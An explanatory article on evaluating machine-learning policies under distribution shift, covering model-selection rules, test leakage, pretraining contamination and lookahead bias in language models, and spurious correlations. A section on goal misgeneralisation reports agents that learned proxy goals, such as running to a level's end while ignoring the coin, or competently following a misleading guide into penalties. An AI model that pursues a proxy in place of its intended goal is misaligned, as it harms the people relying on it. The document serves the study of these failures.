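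The choice of rule can decide which method looks better. In Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the relation between an image and its label changes from one domain to another. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a specialised method that looks for patterns that hold in every training domain. These are the accuracies, in per cent, from the first version of the paper:

| Choose by results on | Ordinary training, average of seven datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
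|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| A left-out training domain | 63.8 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| The test domain | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

A researcher who tuned IRM on the test domain but tuned ordinary training on the training domains could report an 18-point improvement from IRM. The improvement disappears if both methods are tuned on the training domains.

The final version of the paper, from 2021, compares fourteen methods under equal conditions. As with the nine methods in the first version, none beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. Ordinary training also averaged 81.9% on four datasets, against 81.6% for the best published method on each, though it used a larger network than some of those methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that better implementations of the specialised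 methods might still outperform ordinary training.

Leaving out a training domain worked worse than the simplest rule, even though it more closely resembles the real task. Most of the 3.2-point gap comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, the simplest rule averages 69.5% and leaving out a domain averages 68.7%. When there are few training domains, leaving one out also removes much of the training data, so the best setting for the reduced set may not be the best for the full one.

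### Recent work on selection rules

Newer attempts to improve on the simplest rule have gained little accuracy. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, points out that researchers can fit a selection rule to a benchmark just as they can a model. Zaveri therefore designed a rule on two image benchmarks, looking freely at their test results, then froze it and tried it on two others. For each test domain, the rule kept the 16 of 64 settings that did best on pooled records from the training domains. Of these, it favored settings with a high average and little variation across left-out training domains.

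The rule did better than choosing on pooled records alone in five of 14 new test domains and worse in nine. With the two benchmarks weighted equally, its average gain was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +1.0. Results in individual domains ranged from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. The chosen settings met the rule's criterion on the training domains, but this predicted performance on the test domains poorly.

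Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* that no rule based only on training domains can always find the most accurate checkpoint for a new domain. If two checkpoints give different answers to some input, a new domain could consist entirely of that input, with either answer correct, and the training domains don't show which. A rule can still work well if the new domain has something in common with the training domains.

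Candidate models often have nearly the same validation accuracy on the training domains. Liu, Li and colleagues saved 51 checkpoints in each of 540 training runs. In 391 runs, at least two checkpoints had validation accuracy within half a point of the best. Choosing among these by how well their predicted probabilities matched the outcomes gave better probabilities in new domains. On the 360 runs from benchmarks not used to design the rule, accuracy rose by 0.2 points, with an uncertainty interval that included zero.

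Some researchers still tune on the test domain. *PEER pressure* (2025), which presents a method for training on a single domain, did so for its main results, following earlier work. The paper defends this by arguing that averaging the network's parameters makes the results stable. More convincingly, its method still beat the alternatives when settings were chosen on altered training images.

### A third group of domains

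Designers who want to select a model by its performance in an unfamiliar domain can set aside a third group of domains. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) describes this as validation on data that match neither the training domains nor the test domain. With eight domains, the retailer might train on five, select a model on one, and test on the other two. The designers can compare a thousand checkpoints on the validation domain without inflating the final score.

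Researchers may still choose a poor policy. If furniture is the only validation domain, they will probably pick a policy that suits furniture. The final test will then give an unbiased score for a policy that could have been better. Using two validation domains makes this less likely but leaves only four for training.

The other option is to average the test scores of several late checkpoints instead of selecting one. The designers decide before training which checkpoints to include, as in the earlier study of agents trained on WebShop and ALFWorld. The average has no upward bias, because no test score affects which checkpoints enter it. But it isn't much more precise than a single score. With a correlation of 0.75 between checkpoints, averaging four of them reduces the standard error from 8.6 points to 7.7.

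An average of four scores also describes four policies, but the retailer can deploy only one. Averaging the networks' weights instead produces a single policy. SWAD, one of the methods that Liu, Li and colleagues discuss, averages the weights from many points in a stretch of training. Ensemble of Averages combines the predictions of averaged networks from several training runs, so the retailer would have to run all of them for each order. The designers should fix the details of either method without looking at the test domains, and then test the finished policy once.

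### Testing again after a redesign

Designers can also overfit to a test by trying policies one at a time and using each result to design the next. Suppose the first policy does badly on the withheld pet food products because it orders too much of the slow sellers. The designers fix the problem and test again, and by the fifth redesign they have fitted the policy to pet food by hand. The same overfitting happens more slowly when many research groups publish results on one benchmark and build on whatever scored well.

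One defence is to add random noise to each reported score, so that designers learn less from each test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention this option, which comes from privacy research. But a score from a test of 30 cases is already so noisy that adding more noise would leave little useful information.

A stricter defence is to open the test only once. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, did this in a study of whether language models can predict share prices from company news:

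1. They trained their own model on data up to June 2025, used the third quarter of 2025 to search for good settings, and used the fourth to confirm them.
2. They froze the analysis plan and recorded its cryptographic hash, a short code that would change if anyone edited the plan.
3. They kept the outcomes for January to July 2026 behind a software lock, which released them once and logged every access.
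4. They kept a list of every variant they had tried, including the failures.

The model's predictions had an average daily correlation with share-price moves of 0.055 in the first validation quarter and 0.065 in the second. In the final test, the correlation fell to 0.020 and was no longer clearly different from zero. Trading conditions that had looked excellent in both validation quarters also failed in the final test. Some of the fall could reflect a change in the market rather than selection, and the study can't separate the two. Either way, two good validation quarters were not enough to establish the result.

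A retailer could copy most of this with little effort by giving the withheld sales records to someone outside the design team, who would run the final policy on them once and keep the log.

### Data that a model met in pretraining

Many newer policies start from a model that a developer has pretrained on a large, general collection of text or other data. Even if the retailer withholds pet food from its own training, it can't remove pet food from a language model trained on much of the web.

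Whether pretraining invalidates the test depends on what the model learned from it. General knowledge about a product such as cat litter is no problem, because the model will still have it after deployment. If the model has memorised the test records, the score is close to worthless. Knowledge of past events is also a serious problem for a replay of 2020, because a policy that uses knowledge of the pandemic will stock up in time, but it won't have that knowledge about the next one.

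Of the 401 forecasting datasets that Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues traced, only about 24 (6%) were new to all 22 models and could be used to compare them fairly. Each team chooses its own training and test data, so teams often test on datasets that others have trained on. For example, two teams trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand, a third used it for both training and testing, and two more treated it as unseen.

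Dataset names are little help in finding such overlaps. One collection of electricity readings appears under three names. Another dataset contains part of the Australian demand data, divided by 1,000. Two repositories cite the same source for a file of car rides, but one holds Uber's rides and the other Lyft's. An evaluator must therefore compare the numbers, allowing for changes of scale and for daily figures added up into weekly ones. The comparison is worthwhile because documented leaks have improved test scores by more than 50%. Even after the evaluator has removed every duplicate, related series can still overlap in dates, as discussed under shock events.

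### Memory of past events

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether a model would use knowledge of later events when making predictions. They took 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019, in which company executives discussed results with investors. They gave the opening of each to Llama 2, an open model whose training data ran past 2020, and asked it to predict the company's risks for 2020. They instructed the model in the prompt to use only information available at the time.

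The term "COVID-19", which nobody used until 2020, appeared in 12.2% of the answers. Telling the model to ignore the future reduced this leak by almost half, to 6.8%.

The 6.8% is a minimum, because pretraining data about the pandemic can influence a model's answer even when the answer doesn't mention it. For example, "supply chain" is a reasonable risk to list in any year, so no one can tell from a single answer whether that data influenced it. An ordering policy built on such a model might order more flour in February 2020.

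Sarkar and Vafa also asked the model to pick the winners of close elections to the US House of Representatives, which are supposed to be nearly unpredictable. It was right 70% to 80% of the time. This evidence is somewhat weaker because the candidates' biographies came from a website, and a biography updated after the election could reveal the winner.

### Masking names and dates

A model can't recall what happened next if it can't identify the company or year, but text contains many clues to both. When Sarkar and Vafa removed company names from earnings calls, GPT-4 still named the company 70% of the time. Removing product names as well only reduced this to 61%. With dates removed, the model's guesses at the year correlated at 0.79 with the true year.

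Newer models can also identify companies from anonymised news. Dehkordi and colleagues removed names, share codes, people, dates and price moves from their news items, then asked models to pick the company from four in the same sector. Three commercial models were right in 62% to 74% of cases, against a baseline of 28%.

Language models seem much less able to recognise masked data when it is purely numerical. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested language models as traders of Chinese shares, giving them only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from these. They replaced share codes and dates with aliases and asked ten models to identify 200 masked examples. No model's first guess at the share was right more than 3% of the time. No model identified both the share within five guesses and the date to within seven trading days in more than 1.5% of cases.

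This suggests that replacing product names with codes would hide a good deal of information in a table of sales. But sales have stronger seasonal patterns than share prices, so a model might infer the date more easily. For example, a huge jump in toilet-paper sales followed by a slump points to March 2020 even if the dates are removed.

Masking changed how the models behaved. When one model was given the real share codes, it described a company as a "defensive blue-chip", although its data didn't include any description of the company's business. With the codes masked, it made no trades in any of that check's 25 trials. But when the same model could look up market data, its median return was −2.1% with real codes and dates and −1.8% with masked ones, so its memory of the companies wasn't profitable in that case.

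As with product names, masking removes some legitimate information. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites evidence that when earnings calls are anonymised, the loss of useful information usually outweighs the reduction in bias. Not every study checks for this by running its policy both with and without masking. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) built a trading policy on anonymised data and lists the missing comparison among its limitations.

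### Measuring what a model remembers

An evaluator can also test for memory directly. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models only the date of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the US economy had grown at an annual rate of more than 2% in that quarter. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means ranking every strong quarter above every weak one.

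The comparison models were small and trained only on text from before a fixed date. Some scored as high as 0.64, mostly on quarters after their training cutoff, apparently because their default answers for different periods happened to match the economy. A score of 0.6 is therefore not proof of memorization. However, six of seven modern models scored clearly higher than a set of date-limited models whose training text predated all the answers.

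It's less clear how much this memory improves a forecast. When Arunkumar and colleagues used the models to forecast growth from central-bank statements, the memory appeared to reduce the forecast error by a few per cent. Their test could reliably detect only reductions of about 9% or more, so the result is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

Share prices provide many more observations. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes checking whether a model forecasts better in cases where it seems to recall more. *Discussion*, a set of conference slides from May 2026, summarises a test of this kind on stock returns. The model's forecasts were about a third more predictive when its tendency to recall was one standard deviation higher. The effect was no longer statistically detectable for returns from after the model's training data ended, as one would expect if memory had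 caused it.

### Tests that pretraining can't have covered

Masking and memory tests both try to rescue data that a model may already know. Evaluators can also look for data that it can't know:

| Test data | What the model may still know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Newly collected records | Past events that they cover | Later models may train on them after publication |
| Private records | Public events from the same period | Outsiders can't check the result |
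| Synthetic records | The general patterns that the generator copies | They contain only what their designer thought of |
| Records from after the training cut-off | Nothing specific to the period | The period is short and may contain no shocks |

Testing after the cut-off is the only option in the table that uses real events that can't be in the model's training data. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this by having language models estimate economic statistics before their official release.

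Each new language model, like each retrained policy, needs a test period that begins after its training data ends. Only one of the ten short test periods used by Zhu, Zhao and colleagues came after the training cut-off of their main model. Dehkordi and colleagues could open their test data only once, but their test period ended before the release of every language model they used. They have therefore planned another test on news from 22 October 2026 onwards.

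Evaluators also have to know when the training data end. Arunkumar and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, and found that its central-bank texts stopped in November 2022, a year before the documented cut-off. This error was harmless because it only made the period safe for testing look shorter than it was. An error in the other direction would put events from the training data into the test, and most developers don't publish the data needed to check for one.

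Some evaluators compare scores from before and after the cut-off and treat any drop as the effect of memory. Sarkar and Vafa warn that the later period may just be harder to predict. If it is easier, the two scores could match even though memory inflated the earlier one.

The retailer could replay an old shock by building a policy on a date-limited model, trained only on text from before 2020, and testing it on the pandemic. The training text could still leak later information, because someone who assembles old articles today may keep only those about companies that survived. The date-limited models that Arunkumar and colleagues used are also small, at about 1.3 to 1.55 billion parameters. If the retailer plans to deploy a much larger model, the replay tests a different policy from the one it will use.

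For everyday ordering, the retailer can avoid most of these problems by testing on its own unpublished sales from after the pretraining cut-off. If those months contain no port strike, it will have to test the deployed policy on simulated strikes, or on an old strike that may be in the model's pretraining data.

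## From a score on withheld domains to a claim about generalisation

Suppose the retailer draws 20 of the wholesaler's 40 categories at random and tests its policy on them. The policy, which it built on a language model, cuts costs there by 8% compared with the retailer's current ordering rule. The retailer concludes that the policy will do well in new domains. That conclusion rests on four premises:

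1. The policy scored well on properly withheld domains.
2. It did so because of what training taught it.
3. Future domains will differ from the training domains in the ways that the withheld ones did.
4. The behaviour that earned the score is the behaviour the retailer wants.

Suppose the first premise is true: the draw was fair and nothing leaked. The conclusion can still fail if any of the other three premises is false.

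### What training contributed

The withheld categories might be easy, the current rule might be a weak baseline, or the language model might have been able to order stock before the retailer trained it. These invented costs show how to check:

| Policy | Cost in the withheld categories |
|---|---|
| The retailer's current rule | 100 |
| The same rule, tuned on the training domains | 96 |
| The language model before training | 95 |
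| The language model after training | 92 |

Tuning the old rule saves 4 of the 8 points, so half the saving reflects a weak baseline. The untrained model saves one point more than the tuned rule, and training accounts for the remaining 3.

The evaluator can check whether a domain is easy by comparing the shares of the oracle's profit that the learned policy and the tuned rule earn there. If the policy earns 90% in pet food and the rule earns 89%, demand for pet food is probably so steady that any sensible policy would do well.

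Even the last 3 points may have little to do with demand, because the model may mainly have learned to give its order as a single number in the right units. The retailer could test this by training a second copy on the same records with the demand histories shuffled among the products. If that copy also saves 3 points, the saving isn't evidence that the original policy learned which products need more stock.

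Weak baselines are a particular problem for methods designed for distribution shift. *When Shift Happens* (2025) reports that in recent benchmarks on real tabular data, standard methods such as boosted decision trees consistently match or beat the specialised ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found much the same for images.

A large part of a policy's score on withheld domains can come from abilities it had before training on the task. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) trained driving policies on recordings of rural roads on dry summer days, then tested them in a simulator under other conditions, such as night, snow or city streets. The best policy that learned from the camera images alone averaged 57.2% success. Policies that used a large pretrained vision model to process the images first averaged between 84.0% and 88.5%, depending on the vision model.

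The driving data mattered too, because the vision models can't steer. But about 30 points of the best score depended on pretraining, which had almost certainly included pictures of snow and of cities at night. These conditions were therefore new only to the part of the system that steers.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalisation doesn't address pretrained weights. A researcher can therefore follow the definition exactly and still credit a training method with abilities that came from pretraining. Starting every method from the same pretrained model removes differences in pretraining from the comparison.

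### Changed inputs and changed relations

Suppose the policy has learned from cold drinks that each degree above 20 °C adds two units to daily demand. It passes a test on ice cream in a much hotter town, which is only a covariate shift. The retailer then starts selling chocolate, which is a concept shift because each degree above 20 °C lowers daily demand by one unit. On a 30 °C day, the policy predicts 20 extra units but demand falls by 10, so its estimate is 30 units too high.

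Tests in a hundred more hot towns wouldn't have revealed this. No policy can get both products right from temperature alone. A policy needs another input that distinguishes them, or some chocolate sales to learn from.

In a 2023 study of tabular data, Liu and colleagues measured how often this matters. They trained 22 kinds of model, each with 200 settings, on census and traffic data from one place or period and tested them on another. They divided each fall in accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. To separate the two, they compared accuracy on the kinds of cases that occur in both datasets, because unfamiliar inputs can't explain a fall in accuracy on those cases.

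They report 169 pairs of source and target in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of them, a changed relation caused more than half of the fall. (The paper's introduction gives 80%.) The study also shows how well a model's accuracy in the source predicts its accuracy in the target:

| Data | Source and target | Fall in accuracy | Share due to a changed relation | $R^2$ between the two accuracies |
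|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% | 0.19 |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Road accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income | Mostly younger, mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

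The first and last rows have nearly the same fall in accuracy. Among the Californians, the models that did best in the source also tended to do best in the target, but the models' Californian scores were poor predictors of which would do best in Puerto Rico. So the size of a drop doesn't show which kind of shift caused it, or whether the retailer can still use in-domain scores to choose between policies.

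Liu and colleagues chose these seven examples to cover a range of shifts, and built the last one artificially because natural shifts in the inputs alone were so scarce. The table therefore can't show how common each pattern is. The models are from 2023, but a newer model trained only on Californians would have the same problem, because Californian records don't show how education and occupation relate to income in Puerto Rico.

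A little data from the new domain can reveal where the relation has changed. Liu and colleagues fitted a separate income model to each of two places and looked for similar people for whom the two models predicted different incomes. The predictions differed most for college-educated people in business and education jobs. The retailer could do the same with its first few weeks of chocolate sales, and would probably find that the predictions differed most on hot days.

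The harm from a shift also depends on what the policy decides. Suppose every past customer would have paid up to 10.00 for a box of chocolates, and new customers will pay up to 9.99. A policy that still charges 10.00 sells nothing. But if demand falls from 10.00 kilograms to 9.99, a policy that still orders 10 kilograms has only 10 grams left over.

Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki, in *Beyond IID* (2022), prove general versions of both results for a policy that picks whatever would have worked best on past data. When the distribution of demand moves by a small average amount, the ordering policy's worst-case loss is proportionally small. But the pricing policy's worst-case loss can stay large however small the average change in what customers will pay. Charging somewhat less than the price that worked best on past data fixes this. So a good result for ordering in a withheld domain is little evidence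 about pricing there.

Future domains may also combine changes that the test domains contained only separately, so a policy that passes one test in winter and another at night could still fail on a winter night. In the driving study, Mallak and Maalouf found that moving from country to city and from day to night each reduced success by about 31%, and moderate rain reduced it by about 7%. When changes were combined, their losses didn't add up. Some pairs of changes partly offset each other, while combinations of season and time of day were especially harmful.

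### Do in-domain and withheld scores rise together?

If they did, the retailer could improve its policy on familiar products and expect it to improve elsewhere too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found this pattern across a wide range of image tasks. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and scored each on familiar and unfamiliar data. They rescaled the accuracies so that going from 98% to 99% counted for more than going from 50% to 51%. When they plotted the two rescaled accuracies against each other, the models lay close to a straight line on many datasets.

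For satellite images from later years, the line explained 98% of the variance. For wildlife camera photographs from new places, it explained 88% among pretrained models and 54% among models trained from scratch. On several datasets, changing a model's settings or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not away from it. Most models still lost a predictable amount of accuracy on unfamiliar data.

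Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. The most striking is in detecting tumours in tissue samples. Models that were 95% accurate on samples from familiar hospitals ranged in accuracy from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from a new hospital.

Later studies have found the pattern elsewhere. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tests image classifiers under gradually increasing changes and attributes the larger models' better results on altered images to their better accuracy on ordinary ones. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a correlation of 0.81 over 15 tasks and 19 types of model.

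The TableShift result and that of Liu and colleagues seem to conflict because the two studies compare different things. TableShift pools its tasks, and a task that is easy in one domain is often easy in another, which produces a correlation even if the best model changes from task to task. Liu and colleagues fitted a separate line for each source and target, which is the kind of evidence someone needs when choosing between policies for one new domain.

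There is some evidence for language-model agents too. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines CORE-Bench, in which agents reproduce the results of published research. The best agents had solved nearly all the original tasks, so the researchers tested 12 agents on 24 tasks with a different mix of disciplines. The top five were statistically indistinguishable, and the paper concludes that the saturation carried over to these tasks. But with so few tasks, even a 15-point gap between two agents may not be statistically significant.

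Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern arises because most benchmarks leave out the shifts that matter. They are concerned with spurious correlations, which help a model in training but don't hold reliably elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from chest tubes. Doctors insert the tube after the diagnosis, so the model could miss patients who still need one.

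A simplified retail example shows the argument. Suppose a model predicts whether a shop will have a busy day. The weather forecast gives the right answer 85% of the time in every domain. The staff rota gives the right answer 98% of the time in the training domains, because managers there call in extra people when they expect a rush. If the model follows the rota on a share $w$ of days and the weather on the rest, its accuracy is

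$$0.98w + 0.85(1-w)$$

in the training domains and

$$qw + 0.85(1-w)$$

in a withheld domain, where $q$ is how often the rota is right there.

| Days on which the model follows the rota | Training domains | Withheld domain, $q = 0.95$ | Withheld domain, $q = 0.50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Half | 91.5% | 90% | 67.5% |
| All | 98% | 95% | 50% |

When the rota is right 95% of the time, the two accuracies rise together, and the model that relies on the rota most scores highest on the test. When managers set the rota months ahead and it is no better than a coin toss, one accuracy rises as the other falls. The test exposes reliance on the rota only if $q$ is below 0.85. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states a similar general condition, that the misleading correlation must reverse or become much weaker in the test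 domain.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a reversal in the relationship between colour and label. An object's shape determines its label, while its colour matches the label 98% of the time in training and 2% of the time in the test. Ordinary training produced a model with nearly 99% accuracy on the training data and 14% in the test. A model restricted to shape stayed near 85% on both. If colour had matched the label as often in the test as in training, the ordinary model would have scored about 14 points higher than the shape model.

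Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading benchmarks and found that, in most of them, models with higher accuracy on the training domains also have higher accuracy on the withheld domains. They conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for testing whether a model relies on spurious correlations.

No direct reply seems to have appeared. One could defend these benchmarks by pointing out that many of their shifts are real. If rotas are reliable in nearly every shop, following them is sensible, and a test on ordinary shops correctly estimates performance there. That seems right for ordinary shops, but it doesn't help a retailer that is about to buy a chain with fixed rotas. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest finding such cases by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disturb the usual correlations.

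The pattern can also hold on average but fail for many individual cases. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found groups of cases in standard test sets on which models with higher in-domain accuracy did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity.

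A search through thousands of cases will find some such groups by chance. A retailer that tried this could search with half of its candidate policies and check the result with the other half.

### An agent that ran past the coin

A policy can pass every test it has been given for a reason its designers wouldn't accept. The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game where a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. During training, it was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

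The game can generate any number of new levels to withhold, but if the coin is at the end of each one, an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that heads for the end earn the same reward. Even ten million such levels would not distinguish the two agents, so the evaluator has to withhold levels in which the coin is somewhere else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such situations "proxy-distinguishing", because the intended goal and its stand-in, or proxy, require different behaviour.

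Even with the right split, the success rate can wrongly suggest partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent still got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A character running to the end often hits the coin by accident, however, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small lead may come only from avoiding monsters and lava better. An evaluator who suspects that a policy has learned the wrong goal should therefore compare its score with that of a policy built to pursue that goal.

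The retailer could face the same problem. Suppose all its training products keep for months and cost little to store. A policy that learned to keep the shelf full would then place nearly the same orders as one that learned to keep total costs low, even though the training score counts every cost correctly. Testing on withheld pet food and power tools wouldn't distinguish the two policies, because those products also keep for months. Testing on fresh fish would, because a policy that kept the shelf full every day would leave fish to rot.

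In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) distinguish pursuing the wrong goal from losing ability. They studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. The agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down, but when they replaced the expert with a guide that took the wrong order, it navigated skilfully and followed the guide from one penalty to the next. The second failure is worse because a capable policy with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that does nothing useful.

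A more varied training set can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But in a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, it kept heading for the corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large area. Once designers add such cases to training, a test on more of them is an in-domain test, and the agent may still rely on other proxies.

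The length of the test can also matter. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a world with monsters, where shields protect it. During training runs of 25 steps, monsters were nearly always present. In test runs of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed them all, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps didn't have this problem.

It is hard to predict which proxy a policy will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, which matched the original line's colour, 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. The agents' choices between pairs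 of objects were mostly consistent, so they reflected real preferences rather than confusion.

Brown and Young also found that preferences from a first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. If the retailer first trains its policy to avoid empty shelves and later retrains it on total cost, some of the earlier behaviour may remain. The retailer can remedy this in practice by listing everything that always accompanied a good score in training, such as long shelf life, and finding test cases that lack each one.

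### Wording the claim

Suppose the retailer's replay covered January to June 2026. With the invented costs from earlier, it could make any of these claims, from the narrowest to the broadest:

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "In the replay, the policy's costs in 20 withheld categories were 8% below those of our current rule." | Properly withheld categories and a sound replay |
| "They were 4% below those of the same rule after tuning, and 3% below those of the language model before training." | The comparisons that test the second premise |
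| "Across all 40 categories on the wholesaler's list, we estimate that the policy would have saved about 4% over those months compared with the tuned rule." | A random draw from the list, and a margin of error |
| "We expect a similar saving in those categories next year if customers respond to prices, weather and holidays as they did in the test." | Evidence that these relations are stable, and a plan for checking them |
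| "We expect the same for products that spoil within a week." | A separate test on such products, where a full shelf and a low cost require different orders |
| "The policy works in new domains." | More than any test can provide |

The retailer can check the fourth claim's condition against early sales and stop using the policy if the condition fails, but the last claim has no condition to check. As Yu and colleagues explain, we can't expect a model to handle every kind of shift at once, so any claim has to be limited to stated types and degrees of shift.
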